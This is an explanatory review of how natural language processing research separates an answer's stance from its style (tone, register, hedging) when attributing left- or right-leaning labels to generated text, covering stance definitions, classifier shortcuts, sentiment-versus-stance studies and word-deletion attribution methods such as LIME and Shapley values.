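# Separating Style from Stance When Attributing Ideological Content in Generated Text

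## What style, stance and attribution mean

People ask chatbots political questions, and researchers, journalists and other programs label the answers left-leaning or right-leaning. The label may rest on the position an answer takes, and also on how blunt, formal or cautious its wording is. Most methods for explaining such labels come from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Whether these methods can distinguish position from wording depends a good deal on how each is defined.

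Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. One chatbot answers, "Yes. Raise it now. Higher pay lifts working people out of poverty." Another answers, "The evidence may, on balance, favour a moderate rise, although the effects probably vary by region." Both support the policy but have little else in common. A third answers, "No. Leave it alone. Higher pay shuts young people out of work." This answer follows the first almost phrase for phrase but opposes the policy. A label based on position should group the first two answers, while one based on wording would group the first and third.

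An answer's *stance* is its position for, against or neutral towards a named *target*, which may be a policy, a person or a claim. *Style* covers the aspects of how a text is written that can change without changing its stance. It includes *tone*, the feeling that the wording conveys, such as anger or detachment, and *register*, the variety of language suited to a setting, such as a formal report or a casual post. It also includes *hedging*, the use of words like "may", "often" or "roughly" that weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. Because this definition of style depends on stance, any disagreement about what counts as stance also affects what counts as style.

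### Stance towards a target

The definition above is the usual one in computational work. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, used it to label more than 4,000 tweets, and their examples show that a text's stance depends on the target. One tweet, which begins "The pregnant are more than walking incubators", is in favour of the legalization of abortion and against the pro-life movement. A text can also express a stance on a target it does not mention. For example, praise for Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate counts as a stance against Donald Trump.

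At least eight people judged the stance of each tweet, and on average 73.1% of them agreed. They marked fewer than 1% of the tweets as neutral. Far more often, they found no clue to a tweet's stance, but the researchers merged the two answers into one category, "neither". The difference matters for chatbots because an answer that lists considerations on both sides might express neutrality or might give a reader nothing to infer a stance from.

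Stance also differs from sentiment, the positive or negative feeling in the words. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of how the field uses such concepts, reprints an argument that concludes, "A firearm ban will only cause deaths of innocent citizens." The wording is negative throughout, but the stance is pro-gun.

A left-right label describes ideology, which is distinct from both style and stance. Daffara and colleagues call ideology "target-generic" because it is a stable system of ideas that a group shares, whereas a stance concerns one target at a time. A reader can infer "left-leaning" from "supports a higher minimum wage" only by knowing which side favours higher minimum wages. Detectors can skip that step and rely on surface signals. The review lists one-sided terms such as "pro-life" as signals of ideological bias, but it also lists hedges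 ("possibly") and passive constructions ("mistakes were made"), which don't name a position on anything.

### Stance as a way of speaking

Linguists often use "stance" more widely. In *Styles of stance in English*, Biber and Finegan (1989) defined it as the expression, through vocabulary and grammar, of "attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment" about the content of a message. They counted twelve kinds of stance marker, including hedges, in 500 mostly British texts, then grouped texts with similar counts into six "stance styles", one of them called "Faceless". In *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*, Hyland (2008) drew on 240 research articles and divided stance into hedges, boosters (words of certainty, such as "definitely"), attitude markers (which convey surprise, agreement or frustration) and self-mention. Counting all four in an essay on the minimum wage might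 not show which side its author was on.

This usage is still current. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, treats 57 hedging words as stance markers and counts hedges inside quotations the same way as hedges in the paper's own text. Kiesling, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Interactional Stancetaking in Online Forums*, measured stance differently in 68 Reddit threads, by affect, investment and alignment. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, searched the literature of several disciplines and found 28 distinct usages of "stance" in 19 studies. They observed that most earlier work on detecting stance by computer gives either no formal definition or a very broad one.

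So the first two minimum-wage answers share a stance under the computational definition but not under Hyland's. Suppose a detector gives the hedged answer a lower left-leaning score than the blunt one. The difference in scores is an error caused by style under the computational definition, but reflects a real difference in stance under Hyland's.

In *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection*, Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues (2022) studied 370 books of American political opinion with a scheme that separates polarity from certainty. Polarity is whether the writer presents something as true or false, and certainty is whether the writer presents it as certain, probable or possible. Ordinary hedging changes a claim's certainty but not its polarity. The scheme also has a label for writers who stay uncommitted, and these writers express no polarity, so enough hedging can remove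 a stance altogether. Gupta and colleagues note that research on stance towards targets had not yet been connected with research on degrees of commitment.

Enough hedging can turn a claim into a different claim, and the point at which this happens is partly an empirical question. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for scientific text, though that point may be different in political text. Twelve language models rewrote 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Another model listed the claims in each original and recorded whether the rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped each one, or limited it to the tested settings. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, stating that they did not hold or that nobody had shown them.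 In a separate run that asked only for polishing, it retracted 0.2%. Unlike a softened claim, a retracted one does not keep its direction, even if the rewrite reads like the same paragraph in a more careful voice. Two doctoral students who checked the retractions against the full papers found that most corrected an overstatement. The distinction between softening and retracting is still blurry, because two other models that repeated the tracking also found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites but agreed less about which claims it had retracted.

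Hedges are not easy to identify. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) wanted to know whether stance on genetically modified crops goes with a difference in style. They planned to test whether articles for and against the crops differ in how scientific they sound, using hedging as the sign of a scientific tone. Their two annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but disagreed over cases such as "more than threefold", which one of them marked as a hedge. Their automatic hedge detector, trained on biology papers and Wikipedia, was not accurate enough on texts about modified crops, and they did not get as far as comparing the two sides.

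### Two questions called attribution

"Attribution" is ambiguous too. Suppose a detector, a program that scores texts for partisanship, gives the first minimum-wage answer a left-leaning score of 0.90. *Feature attribution* estimates how much each part of the answer contributed to that score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that most of them measure associations relative to some reference input, which equal the effect of changing a feature only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The most direct method is perturbation, such as deleting a word and seeing how the score changes.

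Attribution can also mean explaining why the chatbot wrote the answer that way. The cause may be part of the prompt or an event inside the model. *ContextCite* (2024) formalizes attribution to the prompt. A model receives a context C and a query Q and generates a response R one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, p(R | C, Q), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If removing one sentence from C makes R much less probable, the response depended on that sentence.

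To study events inside the model, researchers use its *activations*, the vectors of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers attribute outputs to internal components with much the same techniques, such as perturbation, that they use for input features. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as political party, from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the label, though the model may not use it.

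The reason the detector gave a text its score can be unrelated to the reason the chatbot wrote the text that way. For example, the score may depend on the phrase "working people", while the chatbot used that phrase because it was instructed to use plain language.

The question about writing is harder to answer because a model also draws on what it learned in training. If a chatbot would support a higher minimum wage with or without an instruction to argue as a progressive, deleting the instruction changes little, so the instruction gets a score near zero. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) showed the general problem with factual material. They ranked passages of a prompt by their contribution to a response, trained the model further on some of the same knowledge, and ranked the passages again. The extra training does not change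 whether a passage supports an answer, so the two rankings should agree. For four attribution methods on the model LLaMA 3 8B, agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A low score could therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its content, and the methods could not distinguish between the two.

### When hedging changes the effect of stance

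Splitting a score into a share for stance and a share for style can mislead, even when we can experiment on a perfect detector. With a fourth answer, "The evidence may, on balance, count against a rise, although the effects probably vary by region", the minimum-wage answers fill a two-by-two table. The scores here are invented, and higher means more left-leaning.

| | Blunt | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
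| Supports the rise | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Opposes the rise | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Support raises the score by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 among blunt answers and by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 among hedged ones, so the average effect of stance is 0.45. Hedging lowers the score of a supporting answer by 0.30 and raises that of an opposing answer by 0.20, for an average effect of −0.05. This average is small because the two changes nearly cancel, but hedging still cuts the effect of stance from 0.70 to 0.20. Statisticians call this an interaction. No sum of a stance share and a style share can reproduce it, and the best additive fit misses every cell of the table by 0.125.

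Interactions also make the credit for a single answer depend on whether stance or bluntness is changed first. The hedged opposing answer scores 0.40 and the blunt supporting one scores 0.90. If the stance changes first, the score rises by 0.20, and bluntness then adds 0.30. If the bluntness changes first, the score falls by 0.20, and stance then adds 0.70. Some methods average over all such orders to get a Shapley value, which here is 0.45 for stance and 0.05 for bluntness. This convention is defensible, but it hides the interaction just as the averages did.

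Real collections of text seldom fill all four cells evenly. If every supporter in a sample writes bluntly and every opponent hedges, the gap between the camps is 0.50, but a researcher can't tell from the sample how much of it is due to stance. Style is then a *confound*, a property that varies with the one under study and that a researcher can mistake for it. Researchers can fill the missing cells with *counterfactual rewrites*, versions of a text that change one property and should leave all others as they were. The method depends on how well the rewrites preserve those other properties, and the retractions that Liao and colleagues counted show that a request for a more careful text can alter its claims.

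The detector in the table scores both hedged answers closer to the middle. Whether this is a fault depends on what the detector is meant to measure. It is an error if the aim is to detect positions, since those have not changed, but it may be correct as a measure of how strongly a text pushes its readers.

### One tax with two names

The table assumes that one can change a text's wording without changing its position, which is not possible with some words. "Estate tax" and "death tax" name the same American tax on what people leave at their death, but opponents of the tax prefer "death tax". The sentence "The death tax applies to large inheritances" takes no explicit position, but many readers will infer one. Mohammad and colleagues told their annotators to count a stance they could infer from the information in a text, even if the text did not explicitly support or oppose anything. Replacing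 "death tax" with "estate tax" changes the side the sentence signals without changing any of its facts.

Philosophers of language have long distinguished the thing a word refers to, its *denotation*, from what the word suggests about that thing, its *connotation*. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two in word vectors, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words. A program learns these vectors from the contexts in which each word occurs, so the same numbers encode both subject matter and partisan usage.

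Webson and colleagues trained two networks, one to map each vector into a denotation space and the other into a connotation space. Probes on each space tried to predict a denotation label and a connotation label. The denotation network minimized the loss

L = σ(error of the denotation probe) + σ(KL(connotation probe's prediction, uniform)),

where KL measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities lie from an even spread over the labels, and σ squashes each term to a value below 1. The network thus did well when its space still revealed the subject but left the connotation probe guessing. The connotation network had the reverse task. A further term required the two spaces together to reconstruct the original vector, since without it the networks kept little beyond what helped the probes. For Congressional speeches from 1981 to 2011, the connotation label was the speaker's party, and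 the denotation label was the bill under debate or its policy topic. For a collection of news articles, the connotation label was the publisher's leaning, and no denotation label existed, so a word-prediction task stood in for it.

The method worked for "estate tax" and "death tax". In the two versions with denotation labels, their similarity started at 0.89, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. It rose by 0.05 and 0.08 in the denotation space and fell by 0.76 and 0.84 in the connotation space. In the news version, it fell by only 0.06 in the connotation space. The method did worse on the pair in the paper's title, "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens". In the version with topic labels, they moved apart in denotation and closer in connotation, both in the wrong direction. In another version, which used Congressional speeches without denotation labels, all 13 test pairs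 moved apart in connotation, but only 5 moved closer in denotation.

The group also built a search engine using the vectors from news text. With the original vectors, 57% of the results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation vectors, results came almost equally from both sides, but the share of relevant documents among the top ten fell from 0.78 to 0.37. The relevance figures are based on ten queries, but a drop of that size suggests that removing the partisanship also removed much useful meaning.

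A deeper limit is that party labels don't separate style from stance. Republicans and Democrats differ in what they call things, but also in what they want and what they choose to talk about, so a network that learns from party labels can treat all of these differences as "connotation", including differences in position. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that connotation covers far more than party. They also found that success in removing information depended on the strength of the probe. After they trained the network against a one-layer probe, a four-layer probe recovered the supposedly removed information as well as if they had not tried to remove it.

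Under a cleaner test that has been proposed, a change of wording is stylistic if it doesn't alter the conditions under which the sentence is true. Changing "the cafe is great" to "the cafe is terrible" fails this test, although research on automatic style transfer had treated it as a change of style. Calling the same woman an "illegal alien" instead of an "undocumented immigrant" passes, as does replacing "estate tax" with "death tax". A detector that takes "death tax" as evidence of opposition to the tax is therefore relying on style, and it will often be right about the stance.

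## Stance classifiers that do not read the target

Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, hid the target from a stance classifier and found that this made little difference to its performance on most of the tweet collections they tried. Every stance has a target, so a classifier should do badly without it.

### Scores with and without the target

Kaushal and colleagues compared two versions of BERT on six collections of English tweets. BERT is a language model from 2018 that researchers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. One version received each tweet with its target, and the other received the tweet alone. The largest collection, WT–WT, has 51,284 labelled examples about five company mergers, four in healthcare and one in entertainment. A tweet in WT–WT is labelled "support" if it presents the merger as likely to happen and "refute" if it presents the merger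 as unlikely. SemEval 2016 consists of the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled. M-T concerns pairs of politicians, the two RumourEval collections contain replies to rumours, and the sixth collection covers the debate over encryption.

The scores below are macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the classifier was correct when it assigned that label with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores across labels, and a perfect score is 1.

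| Collection | Tweet only | Tweet and target | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT–WT, healthcare | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.151 |
| SemEval 2016 | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| M-T | 0.654 | 0.657 | 0.197 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.213 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 0.577 | 0.604 | 0.223 |
| Encryption | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.464 |

For the healthcare mergers, the classifiers were trained on three and tested on the fourth. Human experts averaged 0.736 on the same task, and the tweet-only version beat them on two of the four mergers. Including the target made a sizeable difference only for the entertainment merger, which had little in common with the training material: the score was 0.433 with the target and 0.347 without it.

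The tweet-only version could do so well because nearly every tweet in these collections has a label for just one target. One exception says that Aetna and Humana will probably merge and that Anthem and Cigna probably won't, so its correct label is "support" for the first merger and "refute" for the second. A classifier that sees only the tweet must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Such tweets make up 2% of WT–WT, 0.9% of M-T and none of the other four collections.

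Kaushal and colleagues then looked for the cues. In the healthcare tweets, "approves" was associated with support, and "sues" and "blocked" with refutation. The word "block" alone appeared in 21.8% of the refuting tweets. In RumourEval 2019, more than 75% of the replies that queried a rumour contained a question mark, compared with 11% of the rest. On a sentiment scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), 75% of the RumourEval denials scored below 0.1. The WT–WT averages were 0.237 for supporting tweets and 0.657 for refuting ones, the reverse of what words like "approves" and "sues" would suggest. The sentiment scorer was trained on film reviews and may have misread business news, or the two figures may have been swapped. In either case, the sentiment score carries information about the label.

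Not all of these cues are stylistic. A question mark or an angry tone is closer to style, but "The regulator blocked the deal" reports a fact that bears on whether the deal will happen. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can predict stance without reading the target, but not that it does so by relying on style.

Many word cues are also useful for only one topic. Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021), in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, give the example of "pro-life", which helps with abortion but may be useless for gun control. They trained classifiers on seven topics and tested them on an eighth, repeating this for each of the eight topics. BERT averaged 0.617, and a simpler classifier that only weighs individual words averaged 0.517. Some cues evidently carry over between topics.

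To remove the shortcuts, Kaushal and colleagues built a new collection, tWT–WT, from WT–WT. They gave every merger a negated twin, so that a tweet supporting the merger refutes the twin. They also paired tweets with mergers they did not concern and labelled these pairs "unrelated". To even out the labels, they added negated twins for some of the "comment" and "unrelated" pairs. The new collection has 111,596 pairs. Across the healthcare mergers, the tweet-only classifier fell to 0.26, barely above the 0.22 of random guessing, while the version with the target scored 0.51.

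The tweet-only version collapses by construction, because the same tweet now appears with conflicting labels. The 0.51 is harder to interpret, because a classifier could use the target while still relying on the old word cue. For example, it could learn that "approves" means support unless the target contains the negation marker, and refutation when it does.

### Replies that need no target

Some texts reveal their stance without the target, and a classifier can legitimately exploit this. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, measured how common such texts are among replies to rumours on Twitter. Two annotators read each reply without the tweet that had started the conversation, guessed the reply's stance, and judged whether they needed the original tweet to do so. If a guess was wrong, Li and Scarton counted the reply as one that needed its target.

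In the test set, 72% of the denials were clear without the target. Typical examples were "Fake news" and "This is false". The same was true of 30% of the queries, 13% of the supporting replies and none of a sample of comments. The annotators agreed on 72.5% of their judgements (a kappa of 0.565), so the division between replies that need the target and those that don't is approximate.

That accounts for part of the tweet-only classifiers' success, but some classifiers make little use of the target even when they have it and it is needed to judge the stance. Li and Scarton trained one BERT-type model on replies alone and another on replies with the original tweets. On replies that could not be classified without the target, the model given the original tweets scored slightly lower, at 0.329 against 0.346 on a measure that gives extra weight to support and denial.

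They then blanked out the target, the original tweet, and 70% of the second model's "deny" predictions on these replies stayed the same. When they replaced it with a tweet about another rumour instead, 83% did. Its "support" predictions were more sensitive, with 40% and 54% unchanged. This is better evidence than a comparison of two scores, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

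### Subtracting what the text alone suggests

The same fault appears with political targets. In *SSR*, a paper from the computational linguistics conference COLING, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe a tweet that mocks Hillary Clinton's claim to transparency and asks about 30,000 deleted emails. BERT correctly labelled the tweet "against" Clinton, but also labelled it "against" the feminist movement and atheism, neither of which the tweet mentions.

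To fix this, they trained the classifier on two additional, easier questions: whether the tweet mentions the target, and whether it expresses any stance towards it. Answering either requires knowing the target as well as the tweet. They also built six harder test sets, most of them from the SemEval 2016 tweets. In one, they replaced each target with one the tweet does not mention, so the right answer is always "none".

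A second paper from the same group used counterfactual reasoning. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, estimated what the classifier would have answered from the text alone and subtracted it. Their network has one branch for the text, one for the target and one for the two combined. For each label it computes

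TIE = Y(d, t, c) − Y(d, t\*, c\*),

where Y is the label's score, d the text, t the target and c the combination. The asterisks mark inputs that the researchers replaced with an uninformative constant. TIE stands for "total indirect effect", the part of the score that depends on more than the text by itself. The classifier picks the label with the largest TIE.

Suppose the email tweet paired with the target "atheism" scores 2.0 for "against" and 1.5 for "none", while the text alone scores 1.8 and 0.4 (these figures are invented). An ordinary classifier answers "against". Subtracting the text-only scores leaves 0.2 for "against" and 1.1 for "none", so the answer becomes "none", which is correct.

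Subtracting everything the text contributes would also discard useful evidence. Yuan, Zhao and Qin therefore trained the text branch to predict stance well but do badly on the two easier questions from the earlier paper. They treated features that help only with stance prediction as shortcuts, and features that help with all three questions as part of genuine reasoning about stance.

Both methods raised scores on three of the four test sets. On the ordinary test set, BERT with the target scored 69.2 out of 100, compared with 71.4 with the extra questions and 71.5 with the subtraction. With replaced targets, the scores were 47.1, 59.7 and 56.9, in the same order. On tweets about Donald Trump, a target absent from the training data, they were 28.1, 37.7 and 40.8. On a set with negated targets ("not Hillary Clinton"), where the correct stance flips, all three scored about 18. Random guessing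 would do better, so the classifiers were probably still predicting the stance toward the original target.

Yuan, Zhao and Qin also found that always predicting the most common stance for each target, without using the tweets, scores 67 on the ordinary test set. Using only the tweets scores 67.8. Because either half of the input does nearly as well as both together, this test can hardly show whether a classifier relates a text to its target.

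### Tone that points the other way

Sentiment has done more damage in political research than any other shortcut, because researchers have often deliberately measured it as a substitute for opinion. Bestvater and Monroe (2022) argue against this practice in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, because a writer can support a cause by attacking what it opposes.

In one of their cases, Bestvater and Monroe hand-labelled the tone and stance of 19,612 tweets about the Women's March of January 2017, a set of protests against the agenda of the incoming Trump administration. One supporter of the march complained that a "MISOGYNISTIC PIG" controls the nation, while an opponent praised life in the greatest country on earth and added, "I do not feel a need to protest." Tone and stance matched in 78% of the tweets. But 3,723 of the 5,876 negative tweets were in favour of the march, so counting negative tweets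 as opposition would have been wrong 63% of the time.

They then showed how the substitution changes a political finding. In three bodies of text, they estimated how strongly the writers' ideology predicted their opinion. They measured opinion with a sentiment classifier, with a classifier trained on stance labels, and with a more trustworthy standard. For the tweets, that standard was human labels, and for survey answers about Trump, it was the respondents' own approval ratings. The third body of text was tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the Supreme Court. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of approval for one step towards the conservative end of the ideology scale.

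| Subject | Correlation of tone and stance | Sentiment measure | Stance classifier | Human labels or self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's March | 0.44 | −0.35 | −0.76 | −1.87 |
| Donald Trump | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 2.20 |
| Brett Kavanaugh | 0.03 | −0.005 | 1.37 | 2.16 |

In the first two cases, the sentiment measure got the direction of the relationship right but made it look much weaker than it was. In the Kavanaugh case, the human labels showed that each step to the right multiplied the odds of approval by almost nine. Because both camps wrote angrily, the sentiment measure showed no effect of ideology and suggested that few people of any persuasion wanted him on the court.

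The sentiment classifier used for the Kavanaugh figure, a version of BERT, scored 0.954 at identifying sentiment but 0.582 at identifying stance, so a better sentiment classifier would not have helped. The same model scored 0.938 on stance when trained on stance labels.

That stance classifier did not receive the target either, but it didn't need to, because every tweet concerned the same nomination and the training labels were specific to that target. Its high score doesn't show which features it used. A classifier that only weighs individual words did almost as well, at 0.935, and some supporters' tweets contained the hashtag #ConfirmKavanaugh. In the Trump data, neither the tone label nor the stance label necessarily describes the text itself, because Bestvater and Monroe took an answer's tone from the question (what makes the respondent proud, hopeful, angry or worried) and its stance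 from the respondent's approval rating.

### Style as a sign of one-sidedness

Tone is only one part of style. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) tested a much wider set of features on 1,627 news articles from seven weekdays in September 2016, shortly before the American presidential election. Three mainstream publishers supplied 826 of the articles, three left-wing publishers 256 and three right-wing publishers 545. The paper calls the last two groups hyperpartisan, meaning extremely one-sided.

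Their style features included short sequences of characters, function words and parts of speech, as well as readability scores and the numbers of quotations, links and paragraphs. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on counts of all words, which mostly reflect an article's topic. They always tested on publishers absent from the training data, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising a house style.

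A classifier using style features distinguished hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78 for the hyperpartisan class, compared with 0.74 for one using word counts and 0.66 for labelling every article hyperpartisan. In a more revealing test, a style classifier trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles still recognised 74% of left-wing articles as hyperpartisan, compared with 68% for word counts. When the training data included left-wing articles instead of right-wing ones, the style classifier recognised 66% of right-wing articles, compared with 48% for word counts.

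Style did worse at telling left from right. In choosing between left, right and mainstream, the classifier was correct for 60% of the articles using style and 64% using word counts. The style classifier labelled 66% of the left-wing articles it got wrong as right-wing, but it labelled 60% of the right-wing articles it got wrong as mainstream.

Potthast and colleagues also compared the three groups by *unmasking*, an existing method for checking whether two texts have the same author. A simple classifier learns to separate two sets of texts by their most frequent words. The researchers then remove the words that separate the sets best, train the classifier again and repeat. The classifier's accuracy falls quickly if the sets differ only in a few superficial habits, and slowly if they differ throughout. It fell fastest for left-wing against right-wing articles, which suggests that their styles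 were closer to each other than either was to the mainstream.

The researchers judged these curves by eye, and nine publishers in one week are a small sample. Some of the features may also reflect the type of publisher more than its partisanship. For example, mainstream articles averaged 692 words, and the others roughly 400 to 420. Still, the tests that left one side out support the same conclusion as the unmasking. In this collection, style was a better indicator of how one-sided an article was than of which side it was on. A detector that relies on such features could call a chatbot's answer partisan because it sounds strident, but it would have little basis for labeling the answer left or right.

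### Language models as stance detectors

The classifiers described so far learned from labelled collections and could pick up patterns peculiar to each one. Researchers now often ask a general language model for the stance toward a named target instead, which requires no labelled examples. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025), a review of this work, reports that language models often outperform the older classifiers, though not in every study.

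An early test in Li and Scarton's paper suggests that large language models also make more use of the target. A 30-billion-parameter model built on LLaMA scored 0.419 on the rumour replies when given the original tweet and 0.256 without it. It still scored lower than the small classifier trained on replies alone, which reached 0.477.

*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that tone still misled GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in tests on three collections. Both models tended to answer "support" for positive texts and "against" for negative ones, even where this was wrong. To measure this tendency, the researchers sorted the texts by tone and, within each tone, calculated the model's recall for each stance, which is the share of texts with that stance that it labelled correctly. They then took the standard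 deviation of these recalls within each tone and averaged it over the three tones. A value of 0 would mean that, within each tone, the model's recall was the same for every stance.

This measure also rises if a model assigns one label too often to texts of every kind. The clearest evidence therefore comes from P-Stance, a collection of tweets about Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. The spread was only 5.4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 9.1 for Llama 2 when the researchers sorted these tweets by target, but 23.7 and 23.4 when they sorted them by tone. P-Stance has two labels, so a spread of 23.7 means that the recalls for support and opposition differed by about 47 points on average. On another collection, VAST, GPT-3.5 had a spread of about 28 whether the texts were sorted by target or by tone, and a general bias toward certain labels may explain most of it.

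Telling the models that sentiment was a misleading cue hardly changed the P-Stance figures, which became 23.5 and 24.9. The results of prompting were more mixed than Li and colleagues' conclusion that it does not cure the bias. Four worked examples with reasoning cut GPT-3.5's spread from 27.1 to 18.1 on the SemEval tweets and from 28.7 to 16.3 on VAST, but raised Llama 2's spread on both datasets.

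Li and colleagues also trained a small network to correct the models' stance predictions. Its training data included counterfactual rewrites by GPT-3.5. Some changed a text's tone but were meant to keep its stance, while others reversed the stance. They report that the correction reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

Unequal recall does not prove that a model relies on tone, because opposition expressed in cheerful words is often sarcastic and may be harder for any reader to recognize.

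Aspects of style other than tone can matter too. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on debate posts and tweets. They scored each text's complexity with a readability formula that uses the length of sentences and words. They then compared texts that had the same true stance but differed in complexity:

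EO = p(model says "against" | text is against, simple) − p(model says "against" | text is against, not simple),

and likewise for the other levels of complexity and for "favour". An EO ("equal opportunity") of 0 means that complexity makes no difference. For posts against legal marijuana, Mistral's value reached about −0.4, so it recognised opposition far less often in simple posts than in the rest. GPT-3.5 leaned the same way, and Llama showed little of this pattern. But the collection contains only about 180 posts against marijuana, spread over four levels of complexity. Averaged over all topics, the absolute value was 0.08 for GPT-3.5, 0.07 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral.

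Dubreuil and colleagues also compared tweets in African American English with tweets in Standard American English. In their abstract, they list a link between the African American dialect and opposition to Trump as a main result, but their detailed results show very little dialect bias, and only one model, FLAN-T5, shows a weak link of this kind. None of these comparisons varies the style of the same text, so complex and simple posts may also differ in how openly they state their position.

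Thus, even when the prompt named the target, tone and complexity still shifted the verdicts of GPT-3.5 and the open models of its time. Those models are several generations old by late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models. Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the effect more broadly in *What You Say and How You Say It*, using hand-coded texts in nine European languages on migration, gender and climate change. Their conference abstract describes the design but reports no results.

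## Explaining a stance verdict by deleting words

Comparisons across thousands of texts can show that tone or complexity shifts a classifier's verdicts, but they don't explain why it called one answer left-leaning. To find out, researchers often delete words from the answer and see how the score changes. This works on any classifier, since it requires only the scores. The result is usually one number per word, which suits words that contribute separately, but words that express a stance often affect the score in combination.

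### Three ways to score a word

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe a family of methods that differ mainly in how they remove words and how they combine the resulting scores. The example here is the sentence "The tax cut did not fail". Suppose a classifier scores its support for the tax cut from 0 to 1, with these invented results:

| Text | Words kept | Support |
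|---|---|---|
| The tax cut did | neither | 0.5 |
| The tax cut did fail | only "fail" | 0.1 |
| The tax cut did not | only "not" | 0.4 |
| The tax cut did not fail | both | 0.8 |

*Leave-one-out* removes a single word from the full text and records the drop in the score:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ),

where f is the classifier's score, x the text and x₋ᵢ the text without word i. "Not" gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and "fail" gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. These add up to 1.1, although deleting both words lowers the score by only 0.3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a check called completeness, under which the word scores should sum to the total change between the text and a reference input. Leave-one-out fails that check here.

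*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many random sets of words and summarises the results with a linear formula. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, set out the steps. The program makes altered copies of the text, gets the classifier's score for each, and looks for the weights that best fit

f(z) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ,

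where zᵢ is 1 if the copy z keeps word i and 0 if it does not. The weight wᵢ is the word's importance. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. If all four versions of the tax sentence count equally, "not" gets 0.3 and "fail" gets 0. If each deletion halves a copy's influence, they get 0.43 and 0.13. The explanation therefore depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with the classifier.

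*Shapley values* average a word's effect over every order in which the words could enter the text, as with stance and bluntness in the minimum-wage table. Lin and colleagues give the general formula:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [f(S and i) − f(S)] / C(d−1, |S|).

Here d is the number of words, the sum runs over every set S of the other words, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Adding "not" first lowers the score by 0.1, and adding "fail" next raises it by 0.4. In the other order, adding "fail" lowers the score by 0.4, and adding "not" then raises it by 0.7. The average change is therefore (−0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.3 for "not" and (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0 for "fail".

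The Shapley values sum to 0.3, as completeness requires, but they make "fail" look irrelevant, even though adding it changes the score by 0.4 both with and without "not", in opposite directions. A text of d words has 2ᵈ subsets, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. SHAP is the best-known set of tools for this. One version, Kernel Shapley, fits a linear formula much as LIME does but weights the altered copies differently.

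### Words that act on other words

What all three methods leave out is the interaction between the two words:

0.8 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.8.

This is the change in the effect of "not", from −0.1 without "fail" to +0.7 with it. It is larger than any score the methods gave to either word, but a list with one number per word cannot show it.

Hedges interact with claims in the same way, as in the minimum-wage table. Deleting "may" strengthens the support in "A higher minimum wage may help workers" and the opposition in "A higher minimum wage may hurt workers." The score for "may" therefore reflects the answer's stance as well as its style.

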